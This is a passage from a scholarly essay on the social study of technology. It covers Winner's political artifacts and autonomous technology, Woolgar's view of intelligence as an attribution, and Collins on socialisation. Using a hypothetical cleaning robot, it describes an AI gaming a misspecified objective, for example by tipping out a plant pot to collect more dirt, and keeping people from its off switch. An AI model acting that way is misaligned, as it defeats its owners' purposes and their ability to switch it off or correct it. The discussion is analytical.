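Joerges also doubted the original story. As far as he could find, all the evidence about Moses's intention came from two interviews in Caro's book. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, was the source for the instruction to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had measured a bridge, found eleven feet at the kerb and inferred what Moses had done. Only Shapiro could have known of an order, and he was recalling it decades later. Joerges added that American parkways excluded buses and lorries by rule, with a single exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have let buses in whatever the height of his bridges. People without cars could also reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. Joerges called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" but concluded that the bridges explained little.

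Later measurements favour Caro on one point. Joerges had written that Moses did nothing on Long Island that other parks commissioners did not do. In *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017), Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and found that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the eastbound average as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) summarises a journalist's review of the evidence that used Campanella's work.

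The historian Kenneth Jackson still maintains that Caro was wrong. In City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far*, he cites Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, who attributed their height to cost. That is possible, though other parkway builders presumably had limited budgets too. There is no written order and only one witness to any order, so the intention remains plausible but unproven.

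The claim about the effect is weaker. In *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, Woolgar and Cooper (1999) printed a bus timetable. Berry recalls that they had discussed with the journal's editor publishing the timetable alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published." A timetable from the 1990s would be weak evidence about the 1930s, but City Journal mentions one from the summer of 1937, with several daily services from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. Joerges found a 1951 report in which Moses complained that the fare, 80 cents each way, was driving low-income families to the overcrowded beach at Coney Island. By then, at least, the fare was keeping people away from Jones Beach even though they could get there without a car.

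Joerges and his critics also had theoretical objections, which would apply even if Caro had found a signed order. Joerges held that the power of a built thing lies in authorisation, meaning who may legitimately use it and who gets to decide, rather than in its form. In *Scams cannot be busted*, his reply to Woolgar and Cooper, Joerges (1999) wrote that his case against Winner did not rest on whether the bridge story was accurate. He wanted teachers of social science to handle such parables with care, and he doubted Winner's claim for every technical artifact, not just for bridges. Woolgar and Cooper went further. As Joerges quotes them, the story is an urban legend that no research can settle, artifacts are essentially ambivalent, and "technology does and does not have politics." They did not want their own timetable to settle anything.

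The parkways partly support Joerges, since the ban would have kept buses out even if the bridges had been high. But the bridges were harder to undo than the ban. A later commissioner could lift the ban with a signature, but would then have to rebuild some two hundred overpasses before a twelve-foot bus could use the roads, which was Winner's point about concrete outlasting alliances. Woolgar and Cooper have a stronger argument about the bridges' social effects. Winner moved too quickly from the bridges' clearance, which is measured in inches, to the claim that they "kept Black New Yorkers off the beach," which depends on fares, other routes, and where people felt welcome.

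Winner's harvester example doesn't depend on anyone having given a secret order, so doubts about Moses's motives don't weaken it. Joerges's argument about authorisation does affect it, because a $50,000 machine excludes small growers only where each has to buy their own, and a cooperative might share one. Winner could accept this, since he never claimed that a flexible technology has the same effects regardless of who owns it.

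### What the thesis implies for programs

Winner's definition mentions only hardware, but he listed programs and modes of access among the features that people fight over when an organisation installs computers. His closest example to software comes from David Noble's research on automated machine tools. A record/playback tool repeats movements that a skilled machinist has made on it, while a numerically controlled tool follows a program that someone can write in an office. Much of the equipment is similar, but the choice between the two affects how much managers depend on the machinist. A numerical-control program therefore serves the purposes of the people who commissioned it, possibly against those of the machine's operator.

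*(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) reviews several scholars who later applied the thesis to software. Lucas Introna and David Wood argued in 2004 that the design of facial recognition includes some interests and excludes others, as the design of Moses's bridges did. Jenny Davis replaced Winner's talk of what technologies require with a graded list. In her terms, an artifact may demand or refuse an action, but it may also request, encourage, discourage or allow one. The milder terms suit programs well. MYCIN's advice, for example, encouraged a prescription, but the doctor was free to ignore it.

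MYCIN also shows that a program can embody an arrangement of power that nobody set out to create, because the difficulty of linking three computers helped to leave the doctor in charge. Winner's account fits this case well, since the effects of the harvester and the inaccessible buildings did not depend on anyone intending them.

An effect that nobody chose still differs from an objective that nobody chose. Suppose that Moses did want to keep bus passengers away, and that a bus company responds by ordering buses eight feet tall. Most of the bridges will let them through, because the bridges only block vehicles by height. Now suppose that a program sets the fares, timetables and parking charges for the beach, and that its score rises as fewer people arrive by bus. When the low buses appear, it will raise the fare or cancel the evening service, whichever raises the score more. The bridge embodies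 Moses's purpose only in the sense that he had one when he built it. The program keeps raising its score in circumstances that its designer never considered, and would do so even if the score were a mistake that nobody had noticed. Winner's essay explains how such a score might come to favour one group over another, but it doesn't cover how a machine finds new ways to raise it.

Longo and Coeckelbergh argue that social media algorithms have politics in a new and indeterminate way, because they are constantly recalibrated processes, and that the familiar model of the political artifact cannot capture this. Their argument challenges Winner's advice to look closely at the first design, since a system that changes every day has no point at which its form becomes fixed. But parts of such a system can stay the same. A company can adjust the weights in its ranking of posts every night and still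 rank them by the time users spend reading. The question of who may change that measure remains, and Winner would have recognised it as political.

Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) argues that public debate about AI often skips such choices, and it recommends going back to Winner. Its main example is an October 2025 video lecture by the American senator Bernie Sanders, who warned that AI could destroy perhaps 100 million jobs in ten years and proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the rich. The article faults him for treating AI as a force that arrives from outside society. That is a little unfair to Sanders, who plainly had the technology's owners in mind when he said that it must not just enrich a few billionaires. But the measures the article reports would share out the gains and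 losses once the systems are in use. The equivalent for the tomato harvester would have been to give the pickers unemployment pay and leave the machine's design to the people who were already designing it.

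## Technology out of control without a will of its own

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) looked for the decisions that had shaped bridges and harvesters. Three years earlier, in *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) had examined the idea that technology now follows its own course whatever anyone decides. He collected statements of this idea from unlikely sources. The physicist Werner Heisenberg thought that technical civilisation had passed far beyond human control. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned that people were becoming the servants of the machine they had made to serve them. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, blamed runaway technology for part of what the Nazis had done. Winner rejected Speer's excuse but was struck that so many readers accepted it.

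Winner uses "autonomous technology" as a label for every version of the idea that technology is out of human control. He took the term from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose *The Technological Society* was his starting point. Something autonomous governs itself, so human will does not govern autonomous technology. Winner called the idea patently bizarre, at least on the surface, but too many level-headed people had arrived at it for him to dismiss it, so he set out to find the experiences that had led them to it. He concluded that people have lost much of their control over technology, although no machine has acquired a will.

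### Three assumptions about tools

Winner argues that people come to see technology as out of control when three common beliefs no longer match their experience: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that it is a neutral tool.

The first belief holds for whoever builds a thing, but hardly anyone builds more than a tiny part of what they depend on. Most people are helpless when a complicated device breaks down, and specialists are no better off outside their own field. Winner challenged the second belief by pointing to weapons systems, freeways and power networks that seemed to grow by their own momentum. Engineers had also noticed this problem and responded with cybernetic control systems, which added another layer of technology to manage the existing layers. Winner argued that technology isn't neutral, partly because of the effects of a design and partly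 because people who nominally run a technical system often end up obeying its requirements.

Some of these doubts are stronger than others. Ignorance alone is not loss of control, since someone who has no idea how a lift works can still send it to the third floor. Winner considered this objection and answered that such a person has access to a technology but no say in its design, operation or purposes. He called this "utilization," as distinct from use. The term fairly describes the position of most passengers, but Winner needed other arguments to show that the lift company has lost control too.

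### Stories of living machines

Before turning to institutions, Winner looked at fiction. He used the term "technological animism" for the habit of portraying technology as literally alive, with a will of its own. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a giant computer has taken over the defences of the United States and the Soviet Union. When its designer and the American president plot to disarm it, the computer tells them that their efforts have been amusing and has the conspirators locked up. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops," people live underground, depend on a Machine for everything, and have shrunk in mind and body. The one character who sees what has happened says that only the Machine really lives down there.

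Winner wrote that the life in these machines "is human life transferred into artifice." He illustrated this with Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which engineers have recorded the movements of a machinist, Rudy Hertz, and the recording now does his job, as with the record/playback tools Noble described. Rudy watches the keys of a player piano go up and down and remarks that you can almost see a ghost sitting there. The ghost is a pianist who once played the tune. Winner thought vulgar science fiction films were mistaken to suppose that the life arose in the machine by itself.

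Karl Marx had made the same argument about factories. In his account of alienated labour, workers put their lives into what they produce, and because the product belongs to someone else, it confronts them as a hostile power. Marx described the factory as a mechanical monster with workers as its appendages, but he insisted that a real person, the capitalist who owned it, was in control. Winner thought that twentieth-century writers such as Ellul and Herbert Marcuse disagreed with Marx on this point. In their view, an owner or ruling class may hold a privileged position, but anyone in that position would have to make the same decisions.

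Winner illustrated the point with a famous chess-playing automaton. Edgar Allan Poe went to see it in 1835 and correctly concluded that a man was hidden inside, partly because it sometimes lost, which he thought a pure machine never would. Winner wrote that if Poe were investigating today, he would probably find nobody, since a human being "would only gum up the works."

Winner gave artificial intelligence one sentence in this discussion, remarking that ideas first expressed in the arts had since "graduated to the extremely sophisticated debates" about AI research. He named none of those debates and went on to Marx. This leaves a gap in the argument, because if neither a person hidden inside the machine nor a will of its own explains its moves, something else must.

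### Reverse adaptation

Winner's main candidate is reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." Normally a person wants something, picks a tool to get it, and judges the result by what they wanted. In reverse adaptation, people come to want what an existing tool can deliver. The sociologist Robert Merton had noticed something similar. Mars Hill Audio, introducing a passage from Winner's book, quotes him on how technique turns means into ends. Winner added that nobody was claiming "the car literally drives itself."

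Winner used college entrance examinations in the United States as one of his cases. Schools are supposed to teach writing, among other things, but a computer scores the four-hour examination, so every answer has to be a pencil mark in a square, and the examination cannot measure how well someone writes a page of prose. Many students spend most of their last school year practising the kinds of question likely to appear. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers as saying that if the test did not require writing, schools would not value it and teachers would not ask for it. Once schools aim for good scores, a good score no longer shows that they are teaching what they are supposed to teach. Winner cited the official's remark and a general worry about declining skills but gave no measurements of how students wrote before and after, so the case illustrates the process more than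 it proves it.

Whole organisations can also get out of control. Once NASA, the American space agency, had put men on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, expeditions to the planets and colonies in space. Winner thought the argument for each was that the country should not break up such a capable team. Power companies advertised luxury electrical appliances while warning of an energy crisis. Winner sometimes wrote about such systems as if they schemed, and suggested that a system might treat the goals set for it as one more input to control. But by "system" he meant a large body of people and equipment, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking." Their ordinary motives, such as a manager's wish to save several thousand jobs, can explain everything he described.

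Reverse adaptation has much in common with a wrongly specified machine objective. In both the examination and the cleaning agent that tips out a plant pot, a measure stands in for what somebody wants and then displaces it, although nobody is malicious and nothing has malfunctioned.

The wrong aim is in the cleaning agent's program, but in the schools it is in the people. The agent's owner still wants a clean floor and a living plant, so when she finds soil on the carpet, she knows something is wrong and can have the program rewritten. Teachers, however, now see high scores as success, so somebody has to remember why writing well once seemed important before anyone rewrites the test. The scoring computer also harms students' writing only if people care about the scores, whereas the cleaning agent would tip out pots even in an empty house.

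The two can also combine. Suppose the owner gets tired of the soil and gives her plants away. The agent now does its job well, and after a year or so she may believe she never much liked plants. The objective is still as wrong as it was at the start, but she can no longer notice.

### Systems that nobody steers

People may also want the right thing and fail to get it from a system they command. In his chapter on the loss of agency, Winner traces this failure to complexity, using examples mostly from war. A modern society has more connections between its parts than anyone can understand, and electronics hide many of them inside devices.

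On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm ordered Germany's general mobilisation and then, hearing that Britain might keep France neutral, tried to stop the advance in the west. A single army corps, one of forty, needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, all running to a fixed schedule. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it could not be done. The story supports Winner less than it seems to. Barbara Tuchman, the historian he took it from, cited evidence that Germany could in fact have halted the plan. If she was right, a general stopped the Kaiser, even though the railways could have carried out his order.

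The bombing of North Vietnam is a better case. In 1966 analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses found that it had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's capacity to support the war in the South. American intelligence had carefully counted the damage to bridges, roads and railways, but had not systematically connected those counts to the enemy's ability and will to fight. The bombing could continue without anyone misbehaving, because the planners received figures on damage and the bombers were causing damage.

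Such systems also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. After the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley argued in his defence that he had been an insignificant part of a vast mechanism, while his superiors said they had been too far away to know. Winner observed that both closeness and distance had become excuses, and called complex systems "vast webs of extenuating circumstances."

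The chapter then turns to computer programs, and here the book comes closest to describing danger from a machine itself. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, had disputed Samuel's claim that a computer puts out only what someone has put in. Minsky wrote that a programmer may set up an evolutionary system whose limitations he does not understand, and that he then deserves neither full credit nor full responsibility for the results. Winner suspected that Minsky was thinking of impressive feats at checkers. He asked, "What is to stop an incomprehensible program from developing a lethal edge?" and answered that the programmer certainly would not.

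This counts against the common claim that none of these critics saw danger in the machine. The harm Winner imagined would come from what the program had become, and its maker could not prevent it. But he didn't explain why such a program would become lethal. He mentioned no goal or measure that might guide it, and moved on to whether ethics courses for engineers do any good. Wiener's premise about badly chosen purposes would complete the argument, but Winner did not use it.

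### Frankenstein's flight

The final chapter is about Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which Winner thought Hollywood had badly misread. In the novel, the creature wakes, walks to Victor Frankenstein's bedside, smiles and tries to speak, and Victor runs out of the house. In the morning Victor goes to tell his troubles to a friend, and he does not meet the creature again for more than two years. In the familiar film version, the monster kills because of a faulty part, a criminal's brain that an assistant stole by mistake, which does not appear in the novel.

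By then the creature has learned to talk by eavesdropping on a family and has read *Paradise Lost*. He offers to be docile if Victor will do his duty as a maker. Victor agrees to build him a companion but changes his mind and tears her apart before she is finished, and the creature takes revenge by killing Victor's bride. In Winner's reading, the trouble starts when Victor flees the laboratory. He took the book to be about things "created but not in a context of sufficient care," and thought modern societies had done the same with their technologies, sending powerful inventions into the world and then refusing to think about them.

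Winner's reading of *Frankenstein* is attractive, and closer to the novel than the films are. But he drew his moral from Victor's neglect of the creature and passed quickly over Victor's reasons for destroying its companion. Victor fears that she would think for herself and "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation," and that the pair would have children who might endanger the human race. These are worries about what a made being will want, and better care of the first creature would not have settled them.

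The comparison with technology has the same omission. The creature is dangerous because he wants company and, when he cannot have it, revenge. A freeway that its planners have forgotten has no desires. A program with a badly chosen objective falls between the two, since it does not resent its maker for leaving but keeps working toward the objective after she has gone.

### Could a machine warrant the fear?

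Even if stories about rebellious machines express a social condition, explaining why people tell them does not establish whether machines could rebel. Similarly, money troubles may explain why a family lies awake listening for burglars, but someone would still have to check the locks to know whether the house is secure.

Winner's interpretation weakens the stories as evidence. If people in a society of assembly lines and bureaucracies would tell them anyway, their popularity doesn't show what computers can do. Wiener, however, had cited as evidence a checkers program that beat its programmer.

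Winner's book also leaves open the possibility that a machine could warrant the fear. He ruled out life arising in a machine from nowhere, but a bad objective comes from somebody who typed it in or chose the procedure that produced it. His description of technology as human life cut off from the direction of human minds fits the cleaning agent fairly well. The agent acts on its owner's wish for a clean floor, reduced to kilograms of dirt, while she is at work.

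In a passage he quoted, Ellul went further and claimed that modern people no longer choose between techniques. They record the results and take whichever is most efficient, and "a machine could effect the same operation." Ellul meant this as a judgment on people, but taken literally, it also describes what a program could do. If an official who only compares scores contributes nothing to a decision, his employer can replace him with software that compares the same scores. The software then has an objective that no one consciously chose, and it can do the same damage as the official without a will of its own, just as he did.

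Winner had good reasons for his emphasis in 1977. The Pentagon and the power companies were affecting millions of lives, while the programs that worried Wiener were mostly playing games. Talk of runaway machines can also protect the people in charge. Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, objected that "men may be captives, but only of other men," and Winner granted that the objection made a great deal of sense.

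But a machine that works toward an objective would be a problem for the remedy Winner proposed. He called it epistemological Luddism, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery, though he wanted nothing smashed. Groups of people would agree to disconnect a technology such as television, the telephone or the car for a while and study what they missed and why. They could then decide whether and on what terms to reconnect it. The resistance he foresaw, confusion and something like withdrawal symptoms, all came from human habits and needs.

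A television does nothing to stay plugged in, but a cleaning agent that maximises expected utility might. It collects less dirt if someone switches it off at noon. If it can predict this and can keep people away from the switch without losing much cleaning time, doing so has a higher expected utility. In *Colossus*, the designer and the president tried to disconnect a machine of roughly this kind.

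## Woolgar's sociology of machines and intelligence as an attribution

Someone who saw a cleaning agent block access to its off switch might well say that it wanted to stay on. Winner would have called this animism and looked for the experience behind it, but Steve Woolgar was more interested in the remark itself. He studied attribution, the act of describing something as intelligent, alive, intending or responsible, and asked why people accept such descriptions of some things but not others.

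### Why sociologists left machines out

In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* Woolgar asked whether sociologists had a good reason to study only people. They usually argued that human behaviour is social and a machine's is not, but AI enthusiasts were disputing that sort of distinction. Woolgar found that people in the discussions he surveyed talked a great deal about progress but disagreed widely about what the programs could do. He also found that "intelligence" and "expertise" had what sociologists of science call interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups can interpret the same thing differently.

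Sociologists could help to build AI, as *Expert systems and human knowledge* (Bloomfield 1988) recommended, because both fields study the nature of knowledge. They could also study AI researchers as they had studied biologists, asking how a laboratory gets its money and persuades others that its results are sound. Woolgar thought it more important to study how people distinguish humans from machines, including sociologists, whose discipline depends on that distinction.

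The MYCIN evaluation shows how these last two projects differ. A sociologist of AI researchers would ask why the Stanford team hid the program's identity from the specialists who rated its prescriptions, and whom the result persuaded. Woolgar would also ask why a good rating is enough to show that a doctor understands meningitis but not that a program does.

Woolgar put this kind of question to his colleagues in "Reconstructing Man and Machine" (1987). Some sociologists had been attacking cognitivism, the view that thinking is symbol processing inside the head and that a computer might therefore think too. They argued that thinking belongs to social life. Woolgar objected that they had taken a side in a dispute they could have been studying. Enthusiasts who expect machines to acquire understanding and critics who say they never will both assume that everyone knows what understanding is.

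Woolgar (1989) explained in *Representation, Cognition and Self* that the dispute was so heated because people who argue about what AI can do are also making claims about what human beings are. Some defenders of human uniqueness keep a "reserve" of attributes, so that when a machine takes over one ability, they can point to another that it lacks. Woolgar noted that this had done little to calm people when machines began to imitate human mechanical abilities.

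### The usability trials

Woolgar also watched people draw the line in a workplace. He spent eighteen months as a project manager's assistant at a company that made microcomputers, mainly for schools, and described the experience in "Configuring the User," an essay in Law's *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). The company was developing a new range based on the 286 chip, and later sold the range as the Stratus 286.

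The company's staff talked constantly about "the user," although they sold to primary schools, universities, businesses and government offices. A woman in technical support said the engineers typically had no idea about users. An engineer said there was no point in designing to users' wishes, because users knew only what was already on sale. Staff passed on stories, such as one about a school that left its computer in the box for four months because everyone was afraid of it. Woolgar thought the singular was useful to the staff because it set the company against everyone outside it.

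Early in 1989 the section that wrote the manuals tested them and the machine on people who were supposed to behave like buyers. Because of secrecy, the section could not use members of the public or students from the local polytechnic, and had to settle for two night-shift workers from the factory, its own head, a technical writer, a psychologist working temporarily at the company, and Woolgar. The trials took place in the sitting room of a Victorian terraced house, with bookshelves and a television. A tester set each subject a task, asked how they would go about it and how long it would take, and then watched while a video camera recorded them.

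The testers wanted to see natural behaviour, but they kept interrupting to encourage it. They told subjects to carry on as if they were doing the task normally, or pointed out that a real buyer would already know a certain program. In one trial a tester, Nina, asked a subject, Ruth, to connect a printer. Ruth searched the back of the computer, brought the instruction booklets round to compare them with it, and said she must be "extremely thick." After some discussion Nina declared the task impossible, because the lead they had given Ruth was made for an earlier range and did not fit.

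Woolgar concluded that the company was "configuring" the user, meaning that it was defining who the user was and limiting what that person could do. It did this through its choice of sockets, its manuals, and labels warning that opening the case would void the guarantee. Woolgar compared a machine to a text that its makers write and its users read. A text can be read in various ways, but its organisation makes some readings much easier than others. During the trials, the character of both the machine and the user was still unsettled. The testers were judging whether the computer worked like a real computer and whether Ruth was acting like a real user, and for several minutes nobody could say which was at fault.

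The transcripts support this well, but it is less clear how far it applies elsewhere. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams use Woolgar's essay as their leading example of why scholars of technology should pay more attention to method, and they recommend series of linked studies instead of snapshots. Woolgar's eighteen months of fieldwork were long for a snapshot, but he spent them inside the company. He granted that buyers might find uses the company had not invited, but the essay cannot show how often they did.

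### "Intelligent" as a verdict

Woolgar argues that a community decides what counts as "intelligent", and that its criteria change as machines meet them. In his essay in Law's collection, he considers an armed robbery. A court will ask whether the robber meant to fire the gun, but nobody will attribute an intention to the gun itself. If one person decided that the gun did have intentions, hardly anything would change, because the convention is shared. The conventions are also inconsistent. People call cars temperamental, say that a careless person acted mechanically, and attribute intentions less readily to the very young or the mentally ill.

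Woolgar thought that convention also settles where one thing ends and another begins. One of his examples is the Irku of the Eastern Sahara, who are said to locate a person's consciousness in the nearest carob tree. The Irku are almost certainly a joke, since his authority on them is a Frenchman called Menteur, which means "liar," and a later reassessment appeared in the *Nonesuch Journal of Anthropology*. His better example is crime. Conservatives tend to locate its origin inside the criminal and want to remove that person from society, whereas liberals locate it in upbringing and circumstances and want to repair those. Where people draw the boundary affects what they try to fix, including when a program does harm.

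The claim that the criteria shift is historical and could turn out to be false. The Turing test is a good place to check it because the test consists entirely of a person's verdict. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, describes an interrogator who questions a hidden entity and must decide from its answers alone whether it is a person or a machine. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, expected that in about fifty years a program would be able to fool an average interrogator at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes. He also predicted that by then people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This second prediction is about attribution, and it could come true without anyone running the test.

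Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the Turing test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then decided which was human. They judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 percent of its conversations when its instructions gave it a humanlike persona, and in 36 percent when they did not. For ELIZA, a program then almost sixty years old, the figure was 23 percent. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about whether the test had ever measured intelligence, as one would expect from Woolgar's thesis. The results also recall Ruth and the printer, because it is hard to say whether the model passed, the people who wrote its persona passed, or the interrogators failed.

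But AI researchers had turned against the test long before any program did this well. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, argued that the test should be moved from textbooks to history books because it damaged the field's reputation and coherence. Hayes and Ford gave up the criterion while machines were still failing it, so machines' success cannot be the only reason criteria change. Enthusiasts can also push to change them. Monberg's *Conceptions of the Social that Stand Behind Artificial Intelligence Decision Making* (2006) describes AI researchers and funders trying to redefine intelligence to emphasize calculation, which suits machines. Vaux, whose thesis Woolgar co-supervised, found that accounts of what AI was varied with the audience, and that people marketing AI had always accompanied it with disclaimers of hype.

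A harder problem is that Woolgar's thesis offers no way to tell whether a community changed a criterion to protect its self-esteem or because it learned something. Many people once assumed that good chess required general intelligence. When programs played well by searching through enormous numbers of moves and could do nothing else, it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test. A doctor does the same when she drops a blood test that gives too many false positives. The thesis describes both kinds of change accurately, but someone deciding whether to rely on a program needs to know which has happened.

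### From intelligence to goals

Woolgar was willing to treat intentions in the same way. Near the end of "Configuring the User" he calls his own analysis "specist" because he had transcribed every grunt from the people in the room and nothing from the computer. He then retells the story from the computer's side. In this version, the computer sat uncomplaining throughout, although it "must have known that the plug was not going to fit." He adds a letter in which one computer complains to another that squidgy creatures have been all over its keyboard.

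Woolgar uses the joke to make a serious point. When someone objects that the computer knew nothing and that the description is only a metaphor, he asks what makes descriptions of human intentions anything more than metaphor. He wants to know how the way people talk discredits attributing intentions to computers but favours attributing them to humans. He doesn't claim to have shown that computers have intentions.

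McCarthy and Dennett had also treated a machine's goals as something observers ascribe, but they asked whether the ascription helped anyone predict what the machine would do. Predictive success gives observers a basis for ascribing goals that they may not have for ascribing intelligence. A community can decide whether to call the cleaning agent intelligent or say that it has goals, but neither decision changes what the agent does. Even if everyone agrees that it has no goals, it will still tip out the plant pot, and a visitor who had ascribed to it the goal of collecting dirt would have moved the plant.

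Woolgar could answer that no description of what the agent does is neutral either, since even "tipping out the pot to collect more dirt" is somebody's interpretation of some movements. That is true, but his own best episode is evidence against taking the point very far. For several minutes everyone in the sitting room treated the task as possible and Ruth blamed herself, but the shape of the plug still kept the lead from fitting. Nina's declaration settled who was to blame after the plug had already stopped Ruth.

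When Woolgar discusses alarm about machines, he treats it as evidence of how people think about themselves. He does not share the fear of a machine's objectives, though he does not say it is mistaken. He credits the Stratus with knowledge and patience, and neither causes harm in his account.

### Collins on socialisation and repair

Harry Collins, another British sociologist of science, thought that people and machines differed and that sociologists could explain how. In *Artificial Experts* (1990) he argued that knowledge belongs to communities and that people acquire it by living in them. He called this process socialisation and said that no machine had undergone it.

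He then had to explain why computers seem to manage so well. Part of his answer is that people deliberately do some things in a machine-like way, such as long division, and a machine can take these over completely. The other part is that users repair a machine's shortcomings so easily that they do not notice doing it. Suppose someone five feet nine inches tall uses a pocket calculator to convert her height to centimetres. She multiplies 69 by 2.54, reads 175.26 on the display, and writes 175 on the form. She rounds the number because she knows, from living among people who measure each other, that nobody measures people to a tenth of a millimetre. She will probably say that the calculator told her how tall she was. ELIZA's users did far more repair when they found sympathy in their own rearranged sentences.

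Collins restated the argument in the mid-2010s, in lecture slides for the Cardiff School of Social Sciences. He started from a thought experiment by Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by looking up the replies. The people outside conclude that he understands Chinese. Searle used it to show that correct answers do not prove understanding. Collins thought Searle had assumed too much, because nobody had shown that the room would pass a Turing test. Its look-up table is fixed while the language outside keeps changing, so the room should fail if an interrogator talks to it for long enough.

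Collins replied that a room that updated its table from the internet would still not be socialised. Google ranked pages by popularity, so anti-vaccine sites would feature prominently, whereas a person who has lived among specialists learns whose word to trust. He did not think that a machine needed a human body to become socialised. He cited a woman called Madeleine, who had never fed herself or used her hands to help herself, but was eloquent and well read because she had taken part in conversation all her life. He conceded that his critique, which had worked well for a couple of decades, might be "becoming less secure."

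Collins needs the difference between people and machines to be real. When he studied the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, his method was to treat their findings as social constructions, without claiming that they were nothing more. But in the Cardiff School of Social Sciences slides, he says that his work on AI requires constructivism as a principle. If knowledge is not in fact social, a machine outside society might have it. His term "repair" also assumes that the machine has failed and that an observer can see this when the user cannot. Woolgar would ask how the people involved decided that the machine had failed, as he did with Ruth.

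A machine that kept passing a demanding Turing test without anything like a life among people would prove Collins wrong. It would not refute Woolgar, who would treat the result as another verdict to study. That makes Woolgar's research programme durable, but Collins would be more useful to a hospital choosing between a program and a specialist, because he at least says what kind of mistake to look for.

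### BACON and the sociology of knowledge

In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak argued in the journal *Social Studies of Science* that AI had refuted the sociology of scientific knowledge. He was attacking the "strong programme," which the sociologist David Bloor had set out in 1976. Sociologists who follow it look for social causes of true scientific beliefs as well as false ones. Slezak said that a single discovery made in complete isolation from society would refute the programme, and he thought a computer program called BACON had made several.

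Herbert Simon, Pat Langley and their colleagues had written BACON to find laws in tables of measurements. *Computerized Creativity*, a review of their book in The Scientist, lists the scientists whose laws such programs were said to have found, including Boyle, Ohm, Kepler, Coulomb and Joule. BACON's method is easy to follow by hand. The program divides one column of numbers by another if both rise together, multiplies them if one rises while the other falls, and reports a law if a column stays constant. The table gives simplified figures for three planets, with distance D from the sun in multiples of the Earth's distance and orbital period P in years.

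| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. This is Kepler's third law, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance.

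The journal printed a set of replies. Collins pointed to the work people had done before the program started. They had chosen distance and period from everything one might record about a planet, and had supplied figures clean enough for the pattern to show. Real measurements are never exactly constant, so someone must also decide how much variation to ignore, and the programmers already knew Kepler's law when they made these choices. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan treated discovery much as Woolgar treated intelligence. On his account, calling something a discovery confers a status on it, and that status depends partly on whether it is new to the people concerned. Kepler's law did not meet this condition, because it was more than 350 years old when BACON produced it.

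Woolgar wrote his reply as a coffeehouse conversation about whether anyone could mechanise discovery and the sociological analysis of discovery. He makes a plainer argument in a note to *Representation, Cognition and Self*, where he considers testing a philosophical assumption by building a technology on it and seeing whether it works. He finds the idea intriguing but flawed, because people have to agree on what counts as working, and studies of science had shown that they often don't.

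Slezak was right that nothing in those three rules refers to anyone's class, career or politics, and that any machine applying them to the table will arrive at the law. But his refutation fails because sociologists of knowledge were mostly asking how scientists come to accept certain figures as data and certain formulas as laws. BACON started with figures already accepted as data and stopped before its formula had to be accepted as a law. Collins's objection would be much weaker against a program that found an unknown law in raw instrument readings. Brannigan's and Woolgar's objections would not, since scientists would still have to decide whether to call the result a discovery, and it is hard to think of any program that would count against their objections.

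### Sociology after language models

Sociologists took up the 1985 question again shortly before language models became widely used. Yolgörmez (2019), in *Machines That Collaborate, Disrupt and Make Change Challenge Our Notion of Human-Centered Society*, argues for a sociology of AI in which machines count as social. She criticises the sociologist Alan Wolfe's 1991 argument that machines cannot act in ambiguous situations because they do not interpret meaning. In her view, this argument excludes machines by definition because it equates "social" with "human". She calls something social if it changes the relations it enters into, and she locates agency in people and machines acting together. Lindgren and Holmström, in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, also want researchers to treat technological and human actors as social actors on equal terms.

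These proposals revive Woolgar's question and answer it, which he avoided doing. Yolgörmez redraws the boundary to include machines, whereas Woolgar would have studied how she redrew it. Her criterion may also include too much, since a flood changes the relations between neighbours and few sociologists would call it a social actor.

Collins still takes the opposite view. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024), he accepts that language models handle language startlingly well and can keep up with changing knowledge by learning from the internet, but he denies that this is socialisation. A child acquires a moral sense while learning to talk, whereas a company trains its model on text first and has people correct its behaviour later. Collins thinks this explains why the models produce fabrications as fluently as facts. He allows that future models might acquire something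 equivalent to a childhood, but worries that in the meantime models will socialise their users.

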